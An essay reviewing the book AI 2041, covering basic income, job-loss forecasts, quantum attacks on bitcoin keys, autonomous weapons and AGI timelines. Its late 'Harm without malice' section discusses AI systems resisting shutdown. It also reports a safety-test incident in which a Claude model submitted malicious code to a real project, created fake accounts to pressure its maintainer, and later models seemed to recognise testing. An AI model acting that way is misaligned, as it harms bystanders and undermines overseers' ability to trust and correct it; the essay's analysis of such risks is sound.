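The book's last story brings back something very like a basic income. In the story, which Noema magazine reprinted as *Dreaming Of Plentitude*, Chen describes an Australia with almost free energy, no net carbon emissions and 12 percent unemployment. Young people rioted in the early 2030s because they had not shared in the country's growing wealth. In 2036 the government responded with a Basic Life Card, a monthly allowance that covers food, housing, transport, health and some entertainment for any citizen who opts in.

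The government also introduced Moola, a currency that people earn through voluntary work such as caring for children. A wristband records what they say while they work, and an AI scores it, mainly on how satisfied the other person is but also on difficulty and originality. High scorers' wristbands glow in bright colours. Moola was supposed to reward kindness rather than wealth, but employers can use the scores to choose between applicants. This gives people a strong reason to cheat, and some bribe the people they serve or fake conversations. Aboriginal Australians earn Moola more slowly than others, and critics suspect that the people who confirm their work are biased.

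Keira, a 21-year-old Aboriginal woman, takes a job caring for Joanna, an irritable marine scientist with early Alzheimer's disease. Joanna keeps putting off confirming Keira's work. Near the end she admits she was afraid that Keira would leave once she had her Moola. This is the best detail in the story, because Joanna delays out of affection, not dishonesty or prejudice, and the system records the delay as dissatisfaction.

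The story ends with Keira joining the government's team to "train a smarter AI" that will reward people for realising their potential. This seems unlikely to help, because self-realisation is about as hard to measure as the happiness of the guests in Qatar, whereas Ganesh Insurance had a clear quantity to minimise. People will also try to fake whatever the new AI measures as long as a good score leads to a good job.

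Hernandez objects to the card as well as to Moola. He says it comes with "exchange limitations" to stop unemployed people from spending the money on alcohol and opioids, and he finds this condescending. The evidence mostly supports him. The economists David Evans and Anna Popova reviewed 19 studies of cash payments in poorer countries and found that recipients almost never spent more on alcohol and tobacco, and sometimes spent less. Voters might accept a restricted card more readily, but the problem it addresses seems to be rare.

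### How cheap can things get?

The book calls this kind of economy "plenitude", though the more common term is "post-scarcity", meaning that most goods cost almost nothing to make. In his TIME essay, Lee expects robots to take over the manufacturing, delivery, design and marketing of most goods, and eventually to repair and copy themselves. Goods would then cost only a little more than their materials. He also expects solar power and better batteries to make energy cheap, and many materials to become cheaper.

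As an invented example, a $100 chair might include $50 for labour, $10 for energy, $25 for materials and $15 for land, patents and profit. If labour falls to $2 and energy to $1, the chair costs $43. If materials also fall by half, because robots mine and process them with cheap energy, it costs $30.50. That is much cheaper but not free, and nearly half of it is the $15 that automation hasn't reduced. The price also falls only if competition forces the manufacturer to pass on the savings. Even then, a customer who has lost her wage to the same robots can't afford the chair without something like the Basic Life Card.

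Some things stay scarce however cheap energy gets. Joanna has to wait months or years for a gene-based treatment that might save her memory, because too many people want it. Chen doesn't draw attention to this wait, but it undermines the idea of "plenitude" more than anything Keira says.

The scientist Vaclav Smil, who writes on energy and materials, has a more basic objection, which Gardels put to Lee in a Noema interview, *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*. Lee had written about "dematerialization", the tendency for ever smaller devices to do more. Smil's answer is that phones have become lighter but there are billions more of them, so the total material used in phones has risen. Servers and mines also use large amounts of energy.

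Lee replied, "I agree with this concern." He called for more efficient software and cleaner power, and said that, optimistically, energy might fall to 10 percent of its current cost over the next few decades, though "even that may not be enough". His answer covers energy but not materials, which were Smil's main point. Cheap energy could even make things worse by encouraging people to produce more. Lee's estimate is more cautious than the story, in which energy costs almost nothing by 2036.

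Smil's worry about servers has held up. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI. Goods could still become cheap under his argument, since a chair can become cheaper while the world uses more wood. But "plenitude" could then bring more mining and pollution, which fits poorly with the story because the heroine's patient has spent her life saving a coral reef.

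### Forty percent of what?

Forecasts about AI and jobs often confuse the number of jobs exposed to AI, the number displaced, and the net change in employment. If AI can do most of the work of 100 bookkeepers, all 100 jobs are exposed. If employers cut 30 of them, 30 jobs are displaced. If 35 new jobs appear elsewhere for nurses and electricians, net employment rises by five, but this doesn't help a laid-off bookkeeper who can't do either job.

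Lee has forecast both how many jobs AI could replace and how many it will. Around the publication of *AI Superpowers*, he said that AI would "technically" be able to replace 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within fifteen years. Sinovation Ventures' *A Global AI Expert Identifies the Skills You Need to Thrive* includes his caveat that this doesn't mean it will. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that he told CBS, without the caveat, that AI will displace 40 percent of the world's workers within fifteen years. In 2021 he gave ITU a slower forecast, that AI would replace 30 to 40 percent of jobs in twenty years. Ma's (2024) *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* reports that he later called a forecast of 50 percent by 2027 "uncannily accurate".

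He most recently revised his forecast on 2 December 2026. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, quotes him as calling the 40 percent forecast, which Ganglani dates to 2019, "very conservative", because language models and AI agents had improved faster than he expected. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in 2024, because if half of all jobs were on course to disappear by 2027, a forecast of 40 percent by 2034 would be far too low, not just conservative.

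The available employment figures don't show displacement on that scale. American unemployment was about 4.5 percent in late 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. Unemployment is a poor measure of displacement because it doesn't count people who have found other work, but it would probably be higher if AI had removed a large share of all jobs. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. This fits Lee's prediction that entry-level jobs will go first. If companies stop hiring beginners, it isn't clear where experienced workers will come from, a problem Lee mentions only briefly in his TIME essay.

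Ganglani also cites a September 2026 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. It projects that the American economy will lose roughly 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million, a net gain of 5 million. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only one displaced worker in seven will have a smooth path to a new job. About 160 million Americans are in work, so 36 million is a little over a fifth of all jobs. Lee's figure of 40 percent would mean 64 million lost jobs, and if the number of new jobs stayed the same, the net gain would become a loss of 23 million. The comparison is rough, because Lee's forecast covers the whole world and the two periods differ slightly.

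Lee has also changed his mind about which jobs are safe. In 2021 he listed strategy and creativity among the things AI couldn't do, and his summary of the book added analysis to the list. In December 2026 he put analytical work, brainstorming and strategy among the work most at risk. His revised view exposes the executives in the bottom right corner of his table, whom he had thought safest.

His other two limits have held up better. In Eastmoney's *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑” 做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026), a Chinese report on a book event in August, he recommends work that depends on trust, such as nursing and teaching, and manual work that varies from house to house. He considers a plumber safer than a factory worker because no two homes have the same problem with their pipes. He still believes people have an advantage in taste and foresight, and gives the iPhone as an example of something no data could have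 predicted. But he expects the plumber's advantage to last only five to ten more years. Someone who retrains as a plumber now could be looking for work again well before 2041, which is the cycle he described in his museum talk.

He sees one new kind of job for people, directing AI workers and answering to management for the results. In a December interview, he said every important task needs a human in this role because AI "can't take accountability". He called it the most important job category in a company. It may also be a small one, since he imagined a company adding 10,000 AI workers in the same interview.

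To support everyone else, Lee now wants governments to tax the wealth that AI creates and give the money to displaced workers. As an AI investor, he would presumably pay some of this tax himself, which makes the proposal more credible. It is narrower than a UBI and therefore cheaper, but somebody would have to decide who counts as displaced. An accountant whose employer replaces her with software clearly does, but a graduate whom no accounting firm ever hired has lost just as much and can't point to a job that AI took. Lee also warned that poor countries probably won't have any "AI tycoons to tax".

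## Which dangers does the book treat as gravest, and which does it leave out?

### A stolen fortune

Lee thinks society can solve job loss. He is far less hopeful about autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. These weapons kill people in "Quantum Genocide", the most violent story in the book.

In Lee and Chen's story, a hacker called Robin and her crew work from a derelict fishing boat off Iceland. While trying to steal the fortune of Satoshi Nakamoto, the vanished inventor of bitcoin, they discover that they are being hacked by Marc Rousseau, a physicist who has made a breakthrough in quantum computing. Rousseau, who lost people he loved to climate disasters, takes the bitcoin and buys drones that kill the leaders he blames. He also plans a nuclear attack, which Robin has to help prevent.

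The theft depends on how bitcoin ownership is proved. Each owner has a secret number, the private key k. The owner's software takes a fixed point G on a certain curve and adds k copies of it together, using a special kind of addition, to get the public key, Q = kG. A computer can do this in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling. Working backwards from Q to k would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps with the best known methods, far more than all the computers on Earth could manage.

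A quantum computer could find k much faster with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. In outline, it works like this:

1. The computer's memory consists of qubits, which can hold a combination of many numbers at once. It starts with a combination of all possible pairs of numbers, a and b.
2. It calculates aG + bQ for all the pairs together.
3. Because Q = kG, the result depends only on a + kb. If k is 5, for example, the pairs (2, 3) and (7, 2) both give 17G. The results therefore repeat in a pattern that depends on k.
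4. Reading the memory at this point would give one random pair. The computer first makes the possibilities interfere, as waves do, so that most of them cancel out. An ordinary computer can then calculate k from what remains.

Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. According to one blogger's summary of the book, Lee and Chen give an 80 percent chance that a quantum computer with 4,000 logical qubits, and over a million physical ones, will exist by 2041. Lee was a little vaguer in a February 2024 talk at The Economic Club of New York, saying that nobody was completely sure quantum computing would work, but that it would probably take about ten years if it did.

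Three teams have since described smaller machines that could do the job. At Google, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, assumed superconducting circuits like those Google makes, and their machine would need only 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits. At Oratomic, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, assumed qubits made of atoms that lasers hold and move. The French start-up Alice & Bob assumed "cat" qubits, which almost never suffer one of the two main kinds of error, according to InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026).

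| Design | Physical qubits | Time to find one key |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Fewer than 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Oratomic, fastest version | 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Alice & Bob | 29,600 | 62 minutes |

Oratomic's figures are for a different curve from bitcoin's, but the keys are the same length. Its smallest version, with about 10,000 atoms, would be roughly a hundred times slower than the fastest, so breaking a single key could take nearly three years.

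Speed matters because spending bitcoin reveals the public key, and the network then takes about ten minutes on average to record the payment. Google's machine could do half its work before the key was revealed and would need about nine minutes to finish. Recording times follow an exponential distribution, so a thief could hope to redirect about 41 percent of payments, the share still unrecorded after nine minutes (e^(−9/10)). Oratomic's machine would be much too slow for that, but a thief could still use it to steal old coins whose public keys have been visible for years.

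Nobody can build any of these machines yet. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a survey of the threat, puts the largest quantum computers at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and Google's design needs about 400 times as many. But estimates of the number needed have fallen a long way since 2022, when Webber and colleagues estimated that breaking a key within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. Lee's 80 percent looks reasonable, and the theft may well be possible before the machine he described exists.

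Chen also chose a plausible target. The public keys for Bitcoin's earliest coins are openly visible, and about 1.7 million coins, nearly 9 percent of the total, are still stored that way. Cryptographers have developed signatures that should resist quantum computers, but owners have to move their coins to protect them, and those who have died or lost their keys can't. Babbush and colleagues think the first quantum computer capable of such an attack "may first be detected on the blockchain rather than announced", which is roughly what happens to Robin.

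### The case against autonomous weapons

If Lee is right about the price of drones, though, Rousseau wouldn't need billions in bitcoin. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, an essay for The Atlantic that he adapted from the book, Lee (2021) says a swarm of 10,000 drones could wipe out half a city, and puts its theoretical cost at $10 million, or $1,000 per drone. He ranks autonomous weapons with gunpowder and nuclear arms, and considers them the use of AI that most clearly threatens humanity.

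Lee's first concern is that killing will take less money and put the attacker at less risk. Someone who sends a drone risks much less than a suicide bomber, who has to die for the cause. The war in Ukraine supports the point about money, since both armies use enormous numbers of small drones, many costing only a few hundred dollars, although pilots still steered most of them in 2025. Lee's warning that swarms will be "virtually unstoppable" looks too strong, since both sides stop many drones with jamming and nets. One of his examples is also misleading. He says that "one such drone" nearly killed Venezuela's president in 2018, but by the Venezuelan government's account people were flying those drones by remote control.

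His next concern is accountability. Armies have rules for deciding who is responsible when a soldier kills the wrong person, but if a machine chose the target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can all blame one another. The problem is serious when the weapon does something nobody could have predicted. It is smaller when a commander knowingly sends a weapon into a crowded street, because he is responsible for that decision whatever the machine does next.

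Lee also fears that weapons able to recognise a specific person could be used to hunt down a whole group, which would make genocide easier. The story illustrates this poorly, because Rousseau chooses his victims for their power and influence. Lee himself compares the plot to the Unabomber's attacks on selected individuals.

Lee relies most on the argument that deterrence won't work. A country that launches nuclear missiles can expect missiles in return, but the victim of a drone attack may never learn who sent the drones. Suppose the aggressor would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. If the victim is sure to identify the aggressor, attacking brings a net loss of 40. If the chance of identification is only 10 percent, the expected loss from retaliation falls to 5, leaving an expected net gain of 5. Lee adds that the attacker may be a terrorist group instead of a country,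 and that the fighting could escalate fast enough to end in nuclear war.

This is convincing for a single assassination but less so for the destruction of half a city. Manufacturing, transporting and launching ten thousand drones would leave investigators a lot of evidence. Most large attacks also happen during wars, when the victim has a good idea who the enemy is. Terrorists are harder to deter, because a group with no territory has little to lose from retaliation even if it is identified.

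Lee acknowledges that these weapons could spare soldiers' lives, defend people against assassins and, in a responsible army, avoid civilians more reliably than a frightened soldier does. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has developed this last argument, pointing out that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself. Lee compares such a weapon to a car that brakes automatically before a collision. But unlike the car, which has to avoid everyone, the weapon has to tell a fighter from a farmer, or from a fighter who is trying to surrender.

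Lee considers three remedies and has doubts about all of them. Requiring a human decision for every attack would remove the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive, and a country could easily cheat. Bans have worked fairly well for blinding lasers and for chemical and biological weapons, but the United States, Britain and Russia opposed one on autonomous weapons. Regulation would need a definition of an autonomous weapon and a way to check for violations. Checking is especially hard because a software update could make a remote-controlled drone autonomous without changing what an inspector sees. At his museum talk a month later, according to Parsons, Lee said it was probably too late for a complete ban. He suggested legislation and built-in hardware that detects misuse, and feared that only a catastrophe would make governments act.

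Lee wonders whether countries in the distant future might agree to fight wars only with robots, or only in software. But a country whose robots had lost would still have soldiers and a strong reason to use them.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Midway through its review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, and the talks ended with a decision to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The decision leaves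 open whether any future rules will be binding. Lee had named both countries as obstacles five years earlier, so his pessimism about a ban has been justified so far.

### Why Lee ruled out human-level AI

Rousseau's drones do what he wants, but Lee worried much less about AI escaping human control, because he didn't expect AI to become capable enough. In a passage from the book reproduced in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, he says he doesn't believe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, will arrive by 2041. Researchers had made little progress on creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness. He thought these would probably require "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning", and the field had produced only one in over sixty years.

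If the premises are right, AGI will almost certainly not arrive within twenty years. If breakthroughs occur at random but at a steady average rate of one every sixty years, the expected number in twenty years is one third, and the chance of twelve or more is about 3 in a quadrillion. If AGI needs only one more breakthrough, however, the chance rises to 28 percent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that AGI needs twelve. A single breakthrough is also very weak evidence for a steady rate, particularly in a field that has since attracted far more money and researchers.

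Results from 2026 count against the claim that reasoning and creativity were many breakthroughs away. In October, an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month, three computer scientists solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson (November 2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

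AI has also become better at long tasks, which require planning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold per year. These are largely software tasks, so they don't show equal progress in other work, such as running a hospital.

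Researchers achieved most of this by enlarging deep-learning networks and training them on problems with checkable answers. Lee's argument fails whether or not those steps count as great breakthroughs. If they do, breakthroughs have been arriving every few years instead of every sixty, and if they don't, AI learned to reason without any of his dozen breakthroughs. AGI could still take until after 2041. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert didn't expect AI to outdo top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2050, assuming it happens this century. The institute polled the experts in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

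The remaining items on Lee's list are emotions and consciousness. Nobody has shown that AI has either, but the proofs suggest that it doesn't need them to do difficult intellectual work. In Lee's summary of the book, he and Chen argue that AI won't make people obsolete because faster computers can't give it creativity, common sense and love. AI may well be incapable of love, which is a reason to prefer a human nurse but doesn't limit what AI can do in a laboratory.

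Lee held this position before the book. In 2020 he told Project Syndicate that AGI was "overhyped" and that no known algorithm could produce it. In 2021 he told Gardels that AI might never get there unless researchers found a way to make it smarter beyond adding data and computing power. He had largely changed his mind by his 2024 talk to The Economic Club of New York, where he said he had thought "five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed", about half the number in the book, and that OpenAI had been "proven right". He gave the best system an informal IQ of 300, an exaggeration for early 2024, but called its tendency to make things up its biggest short-term problem.

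He still sees a limit. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (August 2026) reported his view that AI has no "right brain", his term for intuition and creativity, and could never have produced ChatGPT or reusable rockets on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, which offers some support for his view. But this limit is much narrower than the one in the book, and the network problem suggests that AI can have original ideas in at least some fields.

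### Harm without malice

In another passage on Goodreads, Lee lists the perils of AI as bias, security risks, deepfakes, privacy infringements, autonomous weapons and job displacement. He blames them on people who use AI "maliciously or carelessly". This leaves out the possibility that careful, well-meaning people could build a capable system that does great harm anyway.

The argument for taking that possibility seriously doesn't require AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Developers can't write down everything people care about, so they train a system on a score that omits something, and the same omission can do more harm when the system is more capable. Suppose the score is money saved. A weak system finds one plan that saves 10 and does no harm, and another that saves 12 and does 1 unit of harm. It picks the second, for a net benefit of 11. A stronger system also finds a third plan,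 which saves 20 and does 100 units of harm. It picks that one because the score doesn't include harm, for a net loss of 80.

Such a system may also resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. Lee cites Russell on objectives and on weapons, and the insurer in "The Golden Elephant" is a small case of a system given the wrong objective. He doesn't extend this concern to systems that can plan and act widely, presumably because he didn't expect them by 2041. The omission was consistent with his forecast in 2021, but it becomes more serious as that forecast weakens.

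Some researchers think the danger is smaller than this argument implies, because language models learn what people want from human writing, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that this knowledge isn't enough. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

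The researchers had turned off safeguards against hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well outside a test.

In his 2024 talk, Lee called "existential threats" legitimate problems but set them aside to discuss business. When asked about a six-month pause in AI development, he said he would favour one if governments could enforce it and detect cheating, but he thought that was impossible. In the book's summary, he had trusted researchers to invent the equivalent of a circuit breaker. That comparison is weaker for a capable AI because, unlike electric current, it might find a way around its safeguards.

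### Governments that misuse AI

The book's other large omission is the deliberate misuse of AI by rulers. Robbins, who reviewed it from Shenzhen, wrote that powerful AI in the hands of "corrupt and self-serving tyrants" was "unimaginable, or at least unspeakable" in the book. He feared that total surveillance and automated restrictions could keep the worst rulers in power.

The stories include surveillance, such as the cameras in Lagos and the automated health checks in Shanghai, but their main wrongdoers are an insurance company, a militant group, a grieving physicist named Rousseau and a firm that sells fake jobs. None is a government, even though governments have the cameras, the police and the largest military budgets. A state would also find it easier than Rousseau to use autonomous weapons against a whole ethnic group, the danger Lee describes in The Atlantic.

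This weakens his remedies as well as his list of dangers. Lee wants legislation on weapons and regulation of companies, both of which depend on a government that wants to prevent abuse. Federated learning, his favourite privacy technique, keeps personal data on phones and in hospitals, but that is little protection if the police can seize the phone or order the hospital to open its records.

In 2022, Haime asked Chen about Xinjiang, the Chinese region where, as she put it, the government was using its most advanced technology to track and detain Uyghur Muslims. She asked what anyone could do about governments that have the power to regulate AI but use data for their own benefit. Chen answered that "all across the world, we have the same problem". He said that governments were centralising and gaining control over private data, that the pandemic was pushing people to give up their rights,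 and that he saw no alternative at the time.

Chen's answer is bleaker than anything in the book about state power, and in it he concedes much of Robbins's point. He also avoided the case Haime raised, mentioning neither Xinjiang nor the Uyghurs. He was living in Shanghai and could have lost his career or his freedom for publicly criticizing that policy, so one can't infer his opinion from this omission.
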